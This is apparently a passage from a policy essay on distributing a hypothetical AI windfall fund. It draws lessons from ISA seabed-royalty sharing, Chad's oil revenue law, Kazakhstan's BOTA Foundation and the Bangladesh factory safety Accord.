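| Royalties to the ISA | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Left to share | $70 million | $365 million | $709 million |
| Average African country | $344,000 | $1,775,000 | $3,448,000 |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |

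Even $709 million a year is less than 9 cents for each person on Earth. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the study, and the figure of six mines is a guess. The companies' share, 94 to 98 percent of sales, is also less lopsided than it sounds, because they must pay all the costs of mining from it. But the royalty rates come from a model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the ISA, and the ISA itself expects most countries to receive very little at first.

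The choice of formula hardly matters when there is this little money to divide. Doubling the average Pacific island state's share would still bring it less than $1 million a year. The hypothetical AI fund is about 700 times as large as the best year in the table, so countries would have much more reason to fight over the formula.

### Spending the money on shared projects

The main argument for keeping the money together is that splitting it would make each payment too small. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, a 1971 UN report warned that early payments to every government would divide the proceeds into sums of little use. The report suggested concentrating the money on urgent programmes, such as development in the poorest countries.

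The ISA has since developed a plan for a common fund, first called the Seabed Sustainability Fund and now the Common Heritage Fund. It could pay for deep-sea research and for training scientists from developing countries. It could also invest part of the royalties. Future generations would then benefit after the mines closed, and a fall in metal prices would not immediately reduce spending.

When the ISA's Council discussed the idea in December 2021, most of the delegations that spoke supported a fund for marine research. Some wanted it to also cover climate change and infectious diseases, and others asked for regional science centres or special attention to landlocked and small island states. So countries can still disagree about who benefits from a common fund, since a country with many marine scientists might gain far more from research grants than Chad would.

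Bombaka and Tippet object that shared projects are becoming the main benefit by default, because so little would remain for direct payments. They also note that no rule guarantees developing countries a minimum amount. Under the proposed order of payments, the money would go first to administration, then to compensation and the Enterprise (the ISA's planned mining business), and then to the Common Heritage Fund, with any payment to countries coming last.

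This matters for a windfall fund too, because a distributor that may use the money for its own costs, reserves and projects first can keep finding good reasons not to pay recipients. A fixed minimum share for recipients would prevent that, but only if the contract included it from the start.

### Why states have not agreed

The International Seabed Authority's Finance Committee has been working on how to divide seabed mining royalties since 2018 but has not chosen a formula. In July 2026 it was still discussing whether the Common Heritage Fund should share benefits directly or indirectly, and whether to set conditions on how recipient states use the money. It agreed to keep working from draft financial rules it had first considered two years earlier.

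The lack of revenue explains part of the delay, since no country loses anything by waiting. The procedure is also slow. The Finance Committee makes a recommendation to the Council, which makes one to the Assembly of all members, and the Assembly can send it back.

Unlike AI firms before a windfall, countries also know in advance how they would fare under each formula. India has far more people than Palau, and waiting will not change that. The ISA built a website where members can compare their shares under each formula. This transparency is admirable, but it probably makes compromise harder.

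A company that makes a windfall pledge avoids this problem because it can choose the formula itself, without a vote. The IMF's experience suggests that the company should settle the formula before any money arrives, though recipients who had no say in it may see the result as charity on the donor's terms.

### Mining outside the system

The seabed scheme also depends on companies staying in it. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, sought permission to mine under American law instead of waiting for the ISA to finish its mining rules. The United States has never joined the convention, and under a 1980 law it claims the right to license its own citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas (Investing News Network, *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License*, 2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration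 (NOAA), which handles the applications, to speed up its reviews.

The company's American subsidiary applied that month to mine about 25,000 square kilometres. Its 2026 application covers about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

A mine with only an American permit would owe the ISA no royalties under the convention. In the projection above, each of the six mines eventually pays about $160 million a year. If one of them operated under American law, the money left to share would fall from $709 million to about $589 million. The extra supply could also lower export prices for countries that mine the same metals on land, without adding anything to the fund that is supposed to compensate them.

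The greater danger is that other companies would follow. A company that pays the ISA 6 percent of its sales would then be in the same position as a lone signatory of a windfall pledge. It could also move to American law, or press the ISA for a lower royalty. The member states' one defence is that the convention bars them from recognising rights to minerals taken outside its rules, which could make the metals harder to process or sell in their countries. This could matter to The Metals Company, which is considering processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

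The company does not yet have permission to mine. In May 2026 NOAA certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, which allowed an environmental review to begin. Two conservation groups sued on September 30 over the certification of an exploration application, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

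NOAA now expects to decide on the mining application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). PJ Media notes that this decision covers only certification. If NOAA certifies the application, it must still prepare an environmental impact statement, take public comments and decide whether to issue the permit. The Metals Company had hoped to finish the process by the end of March 2027, which looks optimistic now that the certification decision has slipped from October to December. Even so, the company may have an American permit before the ISA's members agree on how to divide royalties.

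## Paying people who live under repressive governments: Chad and Kazakhstan

Any fund that pays people everywhere would send large sums into countries whose governments jail their critics. If a distributor split $500 billion a year equally among everyone on Earth, people in Kazakhstan would get a total of about $1.2 billion a year and people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo nearly $7 billion. Both countries' governments run the police and license the banks and phone companies, so they could try to take some of the money.

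### What a repressive government could gain

In the simplest case, the distributor pays the government, which spends the money on police, soldiers and jobs for its supporters. Earmarking the money may not prevent this. Suppose a government spends $100 million on clinics and $100 million on police, and a fund gives it $50 million for clinics only. The government can cut its own clinic budget to $50 million and give the savings to the police. Auditors will find that every dollar from the fund went to clinics, but the clinics have no more money than before and the police have 50 percent more.

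The money can also weaken citizens' power over their rulers. A government that depends on taxes needs people to work, invest and declare their income, and they can ask for something in return, such as a parliament that controls the budget. A government with another source of income needs them less. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, find both ideas in earlier research on oil. Revenue that replaces taxes keeps pressure for reform from building, and rulers can spend it on patronage and repression to resist the pressure that remains.

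Oil is the best-studied example of governments receiving huge sums without taxing their citizens. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, Wiens and colleagues estimated how a country's chance of being a democracy depended on its political system and reliance on resource income the year before. Greater reliance made autocracies less likely to become democratic, an effect that built up over time, but made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived. Norway and Canada, for example, already had institutions that could hold leaders to account when they found large oil reserves.

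Other research mostly supports a link between oil and autocracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also finds strong evidence that oil increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. According to Brookings' *Book Review* of an earlier book by Ross, oil-rich developing countries were no more autocratic than others until 1980, but had become 50 percent more likely to have autocratic rulers by the time he wrote. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy, though it varied a lot between regions and institutions.

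Sceptics such as Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo suspect the link is a statistical illusion. Dictators might pump oil faster, or some older cause might produce both oil dependence and dictatorship. Ross replies that bad government scares oil companies away. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do, so without a real effect we should see less oil in autocracies, not more. This answers the first suspicion well. The second is harder to rule out, although several studies that compare each country with itself over time still find the effect.

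An AI fund would most resemble oil revenue where its payments were large compared with the local economy. Equal shares of $61 would add less than 1 percent to average income in China but about 12 percent in Congo. Under the seabed formula, which favours poor countries, Congo would get roughly $370 per person, or about three quarters of its average income. If governments received the money, the formula that helps poor people most would therefore also create the most dependence.

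Foreign aid is a closer comparison than oil in that a donor can choose whom to pay and can stop. The political scientist Sarah Bermeo found in *Aid Is Not Oil* (2016) that aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War but on average was not afterwards. Strategically important autocracies could still use it to resist change. This suggests that outside money does not always prop up dictators, at least when the donor wants nothing else from them.

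### Paying whoever holds power

The philosopher Thomas Pogge objects to such payments on moral grounds too. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he points out that if a gang overpowers the guards of a warehouse and sells the contents, the buyers do not become the rightful owners. Yet other countries let a gang that overthrows a government sell the nation's minerals and borrow in the nation's name. Pogge calls these powers the resource privilege and the borrowing privilege. They help the new rulers pay for the weapons that keep them in power, and they give ambitious officers a reason to attempt a coup.

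Leif Wenar develops the argument in *Blood Oil* (2016). He argues that a country's resources belong to its people, a principle most governments have accepted by signing human rights treaties that contain it. In his view, a ruler may sell the resources only if citizens can find out about the sales and object without fear, and companies that buy oil without those conditions are buying stolen goods.

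AI profits belong to a company's shareholders, so a dictator who keeps a pledge payment is not selling his people's property. But once a distributor has promised $61 to every Congolese citizen, it can hardly keep that promise by paying someone who will not pass the money on. An oil importer can say it needs the fuel, but a distributor has no similar excuse because it gets nothing from the dictator.

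Both philosophers object that the money goes to the wrong recipient. Neither thinks citizens should get nothing, so their objection is a reason to find another way to pay them.

### Who would lose if a fund excluded autocracies

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The report comes from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates countries with the help of thousands of experts. Autocracies are home to 74 percent of the world's people, about 6 billion. Most of them live in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough for a democracy. The other 2.3 billion live in closed autocracies such as China, which do not hold multiparty elections for their national leaders.

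Excluding all autocracies from the $500 billion fund would free about $370 billion. Dividing that among people in democracies would raise each person's payment from $61 to about $230, so Germans and Japanese would gain while Pakistanis and Ethiopians got nothing. Most of the world's poorest people live in South and Central Asia, where 98 percent of people live under autocracies, and sub-Saharan Africa, where 66 percent do.

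Excluding people in autocracies would also contradict the main reasons for a global fund, since they too face the risks of advanced AI and can lose work because of it. They mostly had no say in who governs them, so exclusion would punish them for their rulers' conduct.

Excluding only the closed autocracies would be less drastic, but it would still leave out more people than live in all the world's democracies. A distributor that wants to reach most of humanity therefore has to operate under governments it does not trust.

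### Chad's oil law

The World Bank tried to do this in Chad by putting conditions on the government. In 2000 Chad was one of the world's poorest countries, where the average income was about a dollar a day. A group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to develop oilfields in the south and build a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the sea. They would go ahead only with an international development agency as a partner. The Bank joined on condition that Chad pass a law on how to spend its oil revenue, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*.

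Chad passed the law in 1999. The table shows how the law divided the two kinds of payment it covered. The percentages come from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

| Destination | Out of $100 in royalties | Out of $100 in dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for future generations | $10.00 | $10.00 |
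| Oil-producing region | $4.50 | nothing |
| Priority sectors, such as health, education and roads | $72.00 | $76.50 |
| General budget | $13.50 | $13.50 |

The oil companies paid the money into an account in London, from which Chad first had to repay its pipeline loans. An oversight committee then had to approve spending from the oil account. Its nine members were a supreme court judge, the heads of the treasury and the regional central bank, two members of parliament and four people from civil society. The committee had no power to enforce its decisions.

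The first sign of trouble came in August 2000, when Chad spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The agreement with the Bank did not cover the bonus, so the spending broke no rules.

Oil revenue started arriving in late 2003, earlier than expected, and high oil prices soon made it far larger. Chad's annual government revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90 percent of it from oil. War in neighbouring Darfur was spilling over the border by then, and Chadian rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008.

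On December 29, 2005, Chad rewrote the law against the Bank's wishes. It abolished the fund for future generations, used the fund's $36 million to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priority sectors. A week later, the Bank stopped its lending and froze Chad's withdrawals from the London account. But the government then asked the oil companies to stop paying into the account, and for a time they did. One person told the evaluators that the safeguards on the revenue had turned out to be very weak.

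Chad and the Bank made a new deal in July 2006. Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on the priority sectors, not counting security. In principle this was a better rule than the 1999 one, because a government cannot get round it by moving its other revenue to the army. But military spending rose sharply in 2007, and only about 58 percent of the budget went to the priority sectors. In September 2008, at the Bank's request, Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million of its loans for the programme, and the Bank left the oil project. The repayment cost Chad less than two weeks' revenue.

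The evaluators blame the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, and they doubt that any other design would have worked without it. Between 2000 and 2007, Chad's governance worsened on every major measure. President Idriss Déby had promised to respect the presidential term limit but backed its removal in 2005. He won a third term the next year and stayed in office until he died in 2021. This fits the research on oil and autocracy, although the rebels and the war in Darfur also gave him reasons to buy weapons.

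The Bank's conditions still did some good. The evaluators think Chad would have developed the oil without the Bank, perhaps a year or two later, but would have spent less of the revenue on the priority sectors. The producing region used its small share comparatively well. Much of the rest went into expensive building projects, including new facilities that could not open because nobody had budgeted for running them.

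### Kazakhstan's frozen bribes

In Kazakhstan, the money bypassed the government. American prosecutors suspected that US citizens had bribed Kazakh officials to get oil rights, and in 2001 their investigation led to a freeze on $84 million in a Swiss bank account. If Switzerland had returned the money, it would have gone to the government whose officials were under suspicion. In 2007 the United States, Switzerland and Kazakhstan agreed to spend it on poor children and young people through a new body, the BOTA Foundation, which they founded with five Kazakh citizens in 2008. The foundation operated from 2009 to 2014 and, with interest on the frozen money, had more than $115 million to spend.

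IREX's *The BOTA Foundation* (2015) describes how the foundation worked. IREX, an American nonprofit, managed it under World Bank supervision. Five of the seven trustees came from Kazakh civil society, and the American and Swiss governments appointed the other two. The founding agreement banned any payment to the Kazakh government, its officials or their associates, and staff had to declare that they had no connection to the government.

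The foundation still needed the Kazakh government's consent. All three governments, the World Bank and the trustees had to approve the foundation's plans and budget before each release of money from the Swiss account. IREX complains of delays, though it blames the many layers of approval and not Kazakhstan in particular. The trustees wanted the foundation to continue after 2014, but none of the three governments supported their plan.

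The foundation reached 208,654 people. About 154,000 were in a programme that paid poor families cash through bank cards if they met conditions such as sending a child to pre-school or attending health checks. Another 54,000 used services from charities the foundation funded, and 841 received university scholarships.

Evaluators also tested the cash programme in a randomised trial. *The impact of the BOTA foundation's conditional cash transfer programme* (O'Brien, 2016) reports that they randomly chose half of 108 groups of villages to receive the programme first. A year later, 84 percent of poor pre-school-age children in those villages had attended pre-school, compared with 70 percent in the others. The children's main carers were also more likely to have paid work (28 percent against 21 percent).

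Families did not measurably increase their spending, probably because $24 a month per child was less than 4 percent of what a typical eligible household already spent. The AI fund would have the same problem in a middle-income country. Equal shares of $61 a year would bring a Kazakh family of six about $30 a month.

About 68 percent of the foundation's spending went to recipients and charities, and the rest paid for running the programmes and the office. That share rose to 79 percent in 2013, once the systems were in place. Six employees invented 153 households and stole about $194,000, all of which the foundation recovered. These are respectable figures for a new organisation in a country with widespread corruption, although the body that managed the foundation reported them.

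Kazakhstan was an easier case than most. Its government could not get the money any other way, so it lost little by agreeing, and the sums were too small to threaten anyone. In its biggest year, the foundation spent $37 million, about 0.02 percent of the country's economic output. An equal share of the AI fund would be more than 30 times as large, and a government might see an independent body with that much money as a rival.

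### Sending money straight to people

A distributor could pay people through their phones or bank accounts, without going through a foundation. The best argument for this, drawn from research on oil, is that the government could then get the money only by taxing citizens, which would give them back some of the bargaining power that oil revenue takes away.

The money migrants send to their families is the nearest large-scale parallel, and the evidence on it conflicts. Faisal Ahmed found in 2012 that aid and migrants' money together helped autocratic governments survive, partly because governments spent less on welfare when families could pay for it themselves. Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright found in 2015 that migrants' money made democracy more likely in countries with one dominant party. Families with income from abroad depend less on the party's favours. Both effects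 could be real, and which is stronger probably depends on how much a government relies on handouts to win support.

A hostile government could block the payments fairly easily by ordering banks and phone companies to reject them. It could also tax them, as Uganda taxed mobile money transactions at 1 percent in 2018. Fixing the exchange rate is a less visible way to take a share. Suppose a dollar is worth 20 units of local currency on the street but the government makes banks pay out only 10. A person who should get $60 then receives money worth $30, and the government or its favoured banks can keep the difference. In 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and two partner organisations estimated that Syria's government had captured about half of each aid dollar this way in 2020.

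The list of recipients may be the greatest danger. To pay each person once, the distributor needs names, phone numbers and some proof of identity, all of which would be useful to a secret police force. A government could require recipients to show state identity cards and then refuse cards to a minority, as Myanmar has long refused citizenship to most Rohingya. The distributor could store its list abroad, but the local phone company would still see who was being paid.

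Some of these problems grow with scale. Recipients need local currency to shop, so most of the dollars end up with banks and the central bank, which can sell them to importers or to the army. Nearly $7 billion a year would therefore matter a great deal to Congo's rulers even if they never taxed a payment. Prices could also rise where shops cannot get more goods, and a stronger currency would hurt local exporters.

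But scale also gives recipients some protection. A president who blocks a pilot project in three villages annoys a few hundred people, but if he blocks a payment that every family in the country already receives, he takes money from all of them, and they know whom to blame. A distributor should therefore try to start making small payments widely before the large sums arrive.

### Foundations, trusts and goods

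A foundation like BOTA can offer things that cash cannot buy, such as training for local charities. But a hostile government can easily attack it by refusing to register it, freezing its accounts, arresting its staff or demanding seats on its board. The distributor's best defence is to keep the money abroad and release it in stages, which worked in Kazakhstan.

Foundations would be hard to expand, though. BOTA employed up to 142 people, and IREX found that Kazakh charities could use only a limited amount of money, so BOTA had to give out most of the grant money as cash. A foundation spending billions in Congo would be one of the most powerful institutions in the country. Its director would face the same temptations as a minister, and voters could not remove him.

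Holding the money in trust abroad requires no consent. Wenar suggests a similar trust for oil. If a country kept buying oil from a dictator, its trading partners would tax the buyer's exports and hold the proceeds in trust for the people of the oil-producing country until they had an accountable government. A hostile ruler could sue for the money or pressure the country hosting the trust, but he could not tax the money or find out who was due to receive it.

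This safety requires people to wait for their money. If a trust set aside $61 a year for each person and earned 4 percent after inflation, each would have about $1,800 after 20 years. A child who is hungry now would get no help in the meantime, and many older people would die before they received anything. In a country of 100 million, the trust would also grow to about $180 billion, which would tempt anyone who could stage a convincing election. It should therefore promise the money to individuals and never to a future government. Chad's fund for future generations also saved money for later, but the government had access to it.

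Vaccines and textbooks are harder than cash to turn into policemen's salaries, but a government can still hold them up at the border, reserve them for its supporters, or cut its own health budget by the same amount. It can also take bribes from suppliers. Under the United Nations' oil-for-food programme, which ran from 1996 to 2003, Iraq could spend its oil revenue only on approved goods. But Saddam Hussein's government chose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods, and an independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker found that it had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from them.

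The distributor should at least buy the goods itself. Even so, large shipments of free food could ruin local farmers, and donated clinic equipment is useless without nurses, as Chad's unopened buildings suggest. A government that controls the network could also censor free AI services or monitor what people ask them. Donating goods and services makes the most sense when families cannot buy them for themselves, as with a vaccination campaign.

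### Conditions on governments

The World Bank's threats became ineffective in Chad because it could not stop the oil revenue. A distributor would have more leverage because it could stop its own payments. It could make each payment to a government conditional on total spending on health and schools, from all sources, rising by at least the amount of the payment. Chad's experience shows that a government might reclassify other spending, as Chad did with security, or accept the money and miss the target.

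Larger sums would make the threat more powerful but harder to carry out. If payments made up 12 percent of a country's income, stopping them would cause a recession that hurt the poor first, so the government might expect the distributor to back down. It is also hard to defend letting a private body set up by an American company dictate a foreign country's budget, however bad its government is.

Narrower conditions look more workable. The government would receive nothing, and it would have to let payments reach people at a fair exchange rate, without special taxes and without demanding a list of recipients. The distributor could check this by asking a random sample of recipients what they got, which is much easier than auditing a national budget. If the government broke the terms, the distributor could hold citizens' shares in a trust abroad until payments could resume, so the money would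 be delayed but not lost.

### Who decides which governments are repressive

Any rule that treats repressive governments differently requires someone to decide which governments are repressive. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on the wrong side. These include Indonesia and Mexico, just below the line, and Nigeria and Kenya, just above it. About 700 million people live in these four countries, and how their governments are classified could affect their equal shares, which would total around $43 billion a year.

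India's classification matters even more. The number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data, and 1.4 billion of those who lost that status are Indians. A fund that excluded V-Dem's autocracies would therefore have stopped paying Indians nearly $90 billion a year. The Economist Intelligence Unit's rival index still classes India as a flawed democracy. A stricter rule that paid only people in liberal democracies would reach 7 percent of humanity and exclude the United States, which lost that status in V-Dem's 2025 ratings.

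A signatory should not make this judgement, because it would be tempted to be lenient towards countries where it sells products or builds data centres. Its home government might also press it to punish rivals and spare allies. Independent experts would be better, but they would face pressure too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking did not decide who received money, but the Bank dropped it in 2021 after an outside investigation concluded that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position.

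A sliding scale would lower the stakes of each decision, since a small change in a country's score would change its payments only slightly. But a distributor could avoid most of the problem by applying the same test in every country, democratic or not, of whether the money reaches the people it is for. A dictatorship that left the payments alone would then qualify ahead of a democracy that taxed them heavily. Some people will find it distasteful to operate under a dictator on any terms, and his central bank would still gain dollars. But the distributor would at least be judging governments on something it can measure and they can change quickly.

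## An enforceable pledge: the Bangladesh factory safety accord

A distributor will have nothing to pay out unless companies keep their pledges, and OpenAI's profit cap shows how the terms can change under pressure from investors and rivals. One voluntary pledge in the clothing industry has held up fairly well. In 2013 dozens of competing brands signed a contract to make their suppliers' factories in Bangladesh safer, and gave trade unions the right to take them to arbitration if they broke it. The unions used that right against two brands, and both settled.

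### Two signatures short

Fires at two Bangladeshi clothing factories killed 50 workers in 2010. The second factory supplied Gap, Target and the company now called PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. Unions and labour rights groups then negotiated a safety programme with Gap and PVH, according to *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network.

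PVH signed in March 2012 and promised $1 million (SGB Media, *PVH Corp to spend 1mm to improve factory safety in Bangladesh*). The German retailer Tchibo joined in September. But the programme would start only when four major buyers had signed. A minimum-participation clause of this kind could apply to OpenAI's 5 percent plan. In October Gap, which had helped to write the text, decided to rely on its own inspections instead, and no other company signed.

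The 2012 agreement had only two signatures after a year, even though it protected brands from acting alone. That protection gave brands no reason to want the programme. It may even have helped the brands that refused, because there were no competitors already paying for repairs under the programme to compare them with.

In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory killed at least 112 workers. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros responded with a separate proposal that had no binding way to settle disputes and did not guarantee that inspection reports would be public.

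### What Rana Plaza changed

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people and injuring about 2,500. Brands and unions met in Geneva five days later but could not agree on a joint text. On May 5 the unions issued their own text, a revised version of the 2012 agreement, and gave companies until May 15 to endorse it.

H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, announced on May 13 that it would sign. Inditex, the owner of Zara, also agreed to sign, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *CCC welcomes H&M and Inditex decision to sign legally binding Accord* (2013). Almost 40 companies followed within days, and 67 had signed by July 4. The total did not reach 220 until July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, so most signatories joined after the news coverage had faded and the programme was running.

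Public attention alone probably does not explain the rush, because the Tazreen fire also made headlines but produced no signatures. But Rana Plaza killed about ten times as many people, and this time campaigners had a finished contract, a deadline and a list of names. Common Dreams (2013) described a campaign aimed at Gap and Walmart. Smaller brands also knew from H&M's decision that the programme would go ahead and that the biggest buyer would share the cost. It is hard to say how many brands were following H&M and how many were meeting a deadline two days away.

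The new contract had no minimum number of signatures, so each company was bound as soon as it signed. The unions dropped a rule that brands should try to move orders from a failed factory to another one in Bangladesh, and they accepted a six-month limit on wages for workers whose factory had closed for repairs. In exchange, the companies agreed to a five-year programme instead of a two-year one.

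The mostly European signatories seem to have faced an assurance problem, since they joined once a leading rival had bound itself. Gap and Walmart refused to join even after seeing the same companies sign.

### How the contract works

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is an agreement between brands, Bangladeshi unions, and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Because the brands do not own the factories, they promise to use their orders to make suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs.

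A steering committee runs the programme. The unions choose three members, the companies choose three, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, provides a neutral chair. The committee hires a chief inspector who works for none of the companies, unions or factories. The committee may not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

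The inspector has two weeks after a visit to send a report to the factory, its worker representatives and the brands. The report and any repair plan must become public within the following six weeks. If the danger is severe and immediate, the inspector must warn everyone at once. The programme publishes a list of all the factories but keeps secret which brands buy from which factories.

Each brand must require its suppliers to finish repairs by fixed deadlines. It must also make the repairs affordable, either by negotiating suitable prices and other terms or by other means, such as lending the factory money or paying for the work itself. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the brand must warn it and eventually stop buying from it. To reassure factories that do cooperate, brands promise not to reduce orders with their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remains commercially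 viable.

The brands also pay for the inspectors and trainers in proportion to how much clothing they buy in Bangladesh. No company pays more than $500,000 a year for this, or $2.5 million over the five years.

If a union thinks a brand has broken the contract, it first complains to the steering committee, which has 21 days to decide. Either side can then go to arbitration, where private judges chosen under the contract give a final ruling. A court in the brand's home country can enforce that ruling under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration awards. The unions can therefore pursue a Swedish or American company without relying on Bangladeshi courts.

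### Two brands in The Hague

In July and October 2016, the unions IndustriALL and UNI began cases against two brands. They accused both of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time or to agree terms that made the repairs affordable. The unions wanted the brands to put the cost of repairs into a protected account and to pay workers extra for the danger.

The brands first tried to stop the cases on procedural grounds. The steering committee had failed to reach a decision, and in the second case its three company members had voted against its three union members. The brands argued that the contract allowed arbitration only as an appeal against a decision, and that a deadlock did not count as a decision. If this had succeeded, the companies could have blocked any future case by voting together. In September 2017, the arbitrators rejected the argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's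 *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

The brands also objected, with some reason, that the arbitration clause was defective because it specified neither a seat for the proceedings nor an institution to run them. They agreed to arbitrate these two disputes anyway, but a company determined to resist might have spent years litigating the clause. The 2018 version of the contract specifies arbitration in The Hague, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body.

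The first brand settled in December 2017 for an undisclosed amount. The second settled in January 2018 and agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers, according to IndustriALL. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that both had met the terms of their settlements by June.

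The cases took 15 to 17 months from filing to settlement, which is fairly quick for a new kind of contract. The $2.3 million is nearly as much as the largest brands would pay in fees over five years, but it comes to only about $13,000 per factory for repairs. Because the arbitrators never ruled on the accusations, it is still unclear what a brand must do to make repairs "financially feasible". They also kept the brands' names secret, which spared both companies the public criticism that had helped persuade brands to sign in 2013.

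The law firm Covington & Burling represented the unions free of charge, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

### A weaker rival with similar repair figures

Gap, Walmart and 15 other North American companies objected to the Accord's legal terms and announced their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013. One representative told Inter Press Service that the terms exposed companies in the United States and Canada to "potentially unlimited legal liability". An H&M manager, however, said that the binding terms were "not a big issue", according to FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*. The retailers' fear looks exaggerated now that the only published settlement is $2.3 million, although their lawyers could not have known that in 2013.

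The Alliance had inspections, training and repair plans too. The main differences were in who controlled the scheme and who could enforce it.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the contract | Brands and unions | Brands only |
| Control of inspections | Independent chief inspector | Experts under the Alliance's board |
| Money for repairs | Brands must make repairs affordable | Brands may offer loans |
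| Right to refuse unsafe work | From 2013 | From April 2014 |
| Action against a brand | Unions can go to arbitration | Workers can report a breach to the companies |

Most of this comparison comes from *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and the Gap/Walmart scheme* by Clean Clothes Campaign, which is not a neutral source because it helped create the Accord. In *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite*, the law professor Bjoern Fasterling corrects the comparison by pointing out that members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety also took on legally binding duties to fund their scheme. But the members were the only parties to the Alliance's *Members Agreement*, and companies rarely sue each other for doing too little for another employer's workers.

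The Alliance nonetheless reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of repairs by the end of 2018, including 90 percent of those most critical to safety, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). The Accord's average was 84 percent in April 2018, and a Bangladeshi manufacturer writing in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza* puts it at about 90 percent by October.

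These figures suggest that enforceable contracts don't explain everything. But they may overstate the Alliance's success, because it had dropped 178 factories for lack of progress, according to New Age's *Alliance announces end of its tenure* (2018). If the 93 percent left those factories out, it would omit the worst cases. The Alliance also worked alongside the Accord, whose public reports gave it a standard to match. Still, both schemes could threaten a factory with the loss of its orders, and that threat probably explains much of the progress under each.

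Enforceability seems to have mattered more for how long the brands stayed. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and its members planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. The Accord's brands are still under a binding contract with the unions.

### Suppliers' costs and a hostile court

The factories had to pay for most repairs unless a brand chose to help. The brands' duty to make repairs affordable was meant to stop them from demanding safer buildings and lower prices at the same time. But the labour researcher Mark Anner found in *Binding Power* (2018) that the prices buyers paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen by about 13 percent since Rana Plaza. It is easier for an outsider to check whether a factory has installed a fire door than whether a brand's price for a shirt leaves enough money to buy one. Garrett Brown, a workplace safety expert who supported the Accord,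 had warned in 2013 that no agreement could overcome the industry's business model.

Many factory owners and officials also resented foreign inspectors who could cut a business off from its customers. In 2018 Bangladesh's High Court issued a restraining order that would have ended the Accord's work in the country after November 30. *Bangladesh and sweat shop labour* (Socialism Or Your Money Back, 2018) reproduces a statement warning that responsible brands might then have to suspend their orders. The Accord survived by agreeing to hand its Bangladeshi operations to a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Factory owners hold a third of its board seats.

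A year later, the brands' own commitment was in doubt. With the contract about to expire in 2021, unions threatened to leave the new council unless companies remained legally bound, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months*. Without the unions, only brands and factory owners would have run the safety scheme, and that would have been hard to defend in public. The brands signed a new binding agreement that year.

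### The International Accord in 2026

The 2021 agreement, called the International Accord, allowed the programme to expand beyond Bangladesh, and a Pakistani branch began in 2023. In September 2026 the Accord reported 300 signatories, the most so far. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan.

Inspectors had recorded 297,126 safety problems in Bangladesh by September 30, 2026, and the average factory had completed 81 percent of its repairs, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. That average is slightly lower than in 2018, probably because inspectors keep finding new problems and new factories keep joining. Hundreds of factories still have repairs to finish. The programme covers only part of the industry. A fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people behind locked exits at a garment factory and chemical warehouse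 that apparently supplied none of the signatories.

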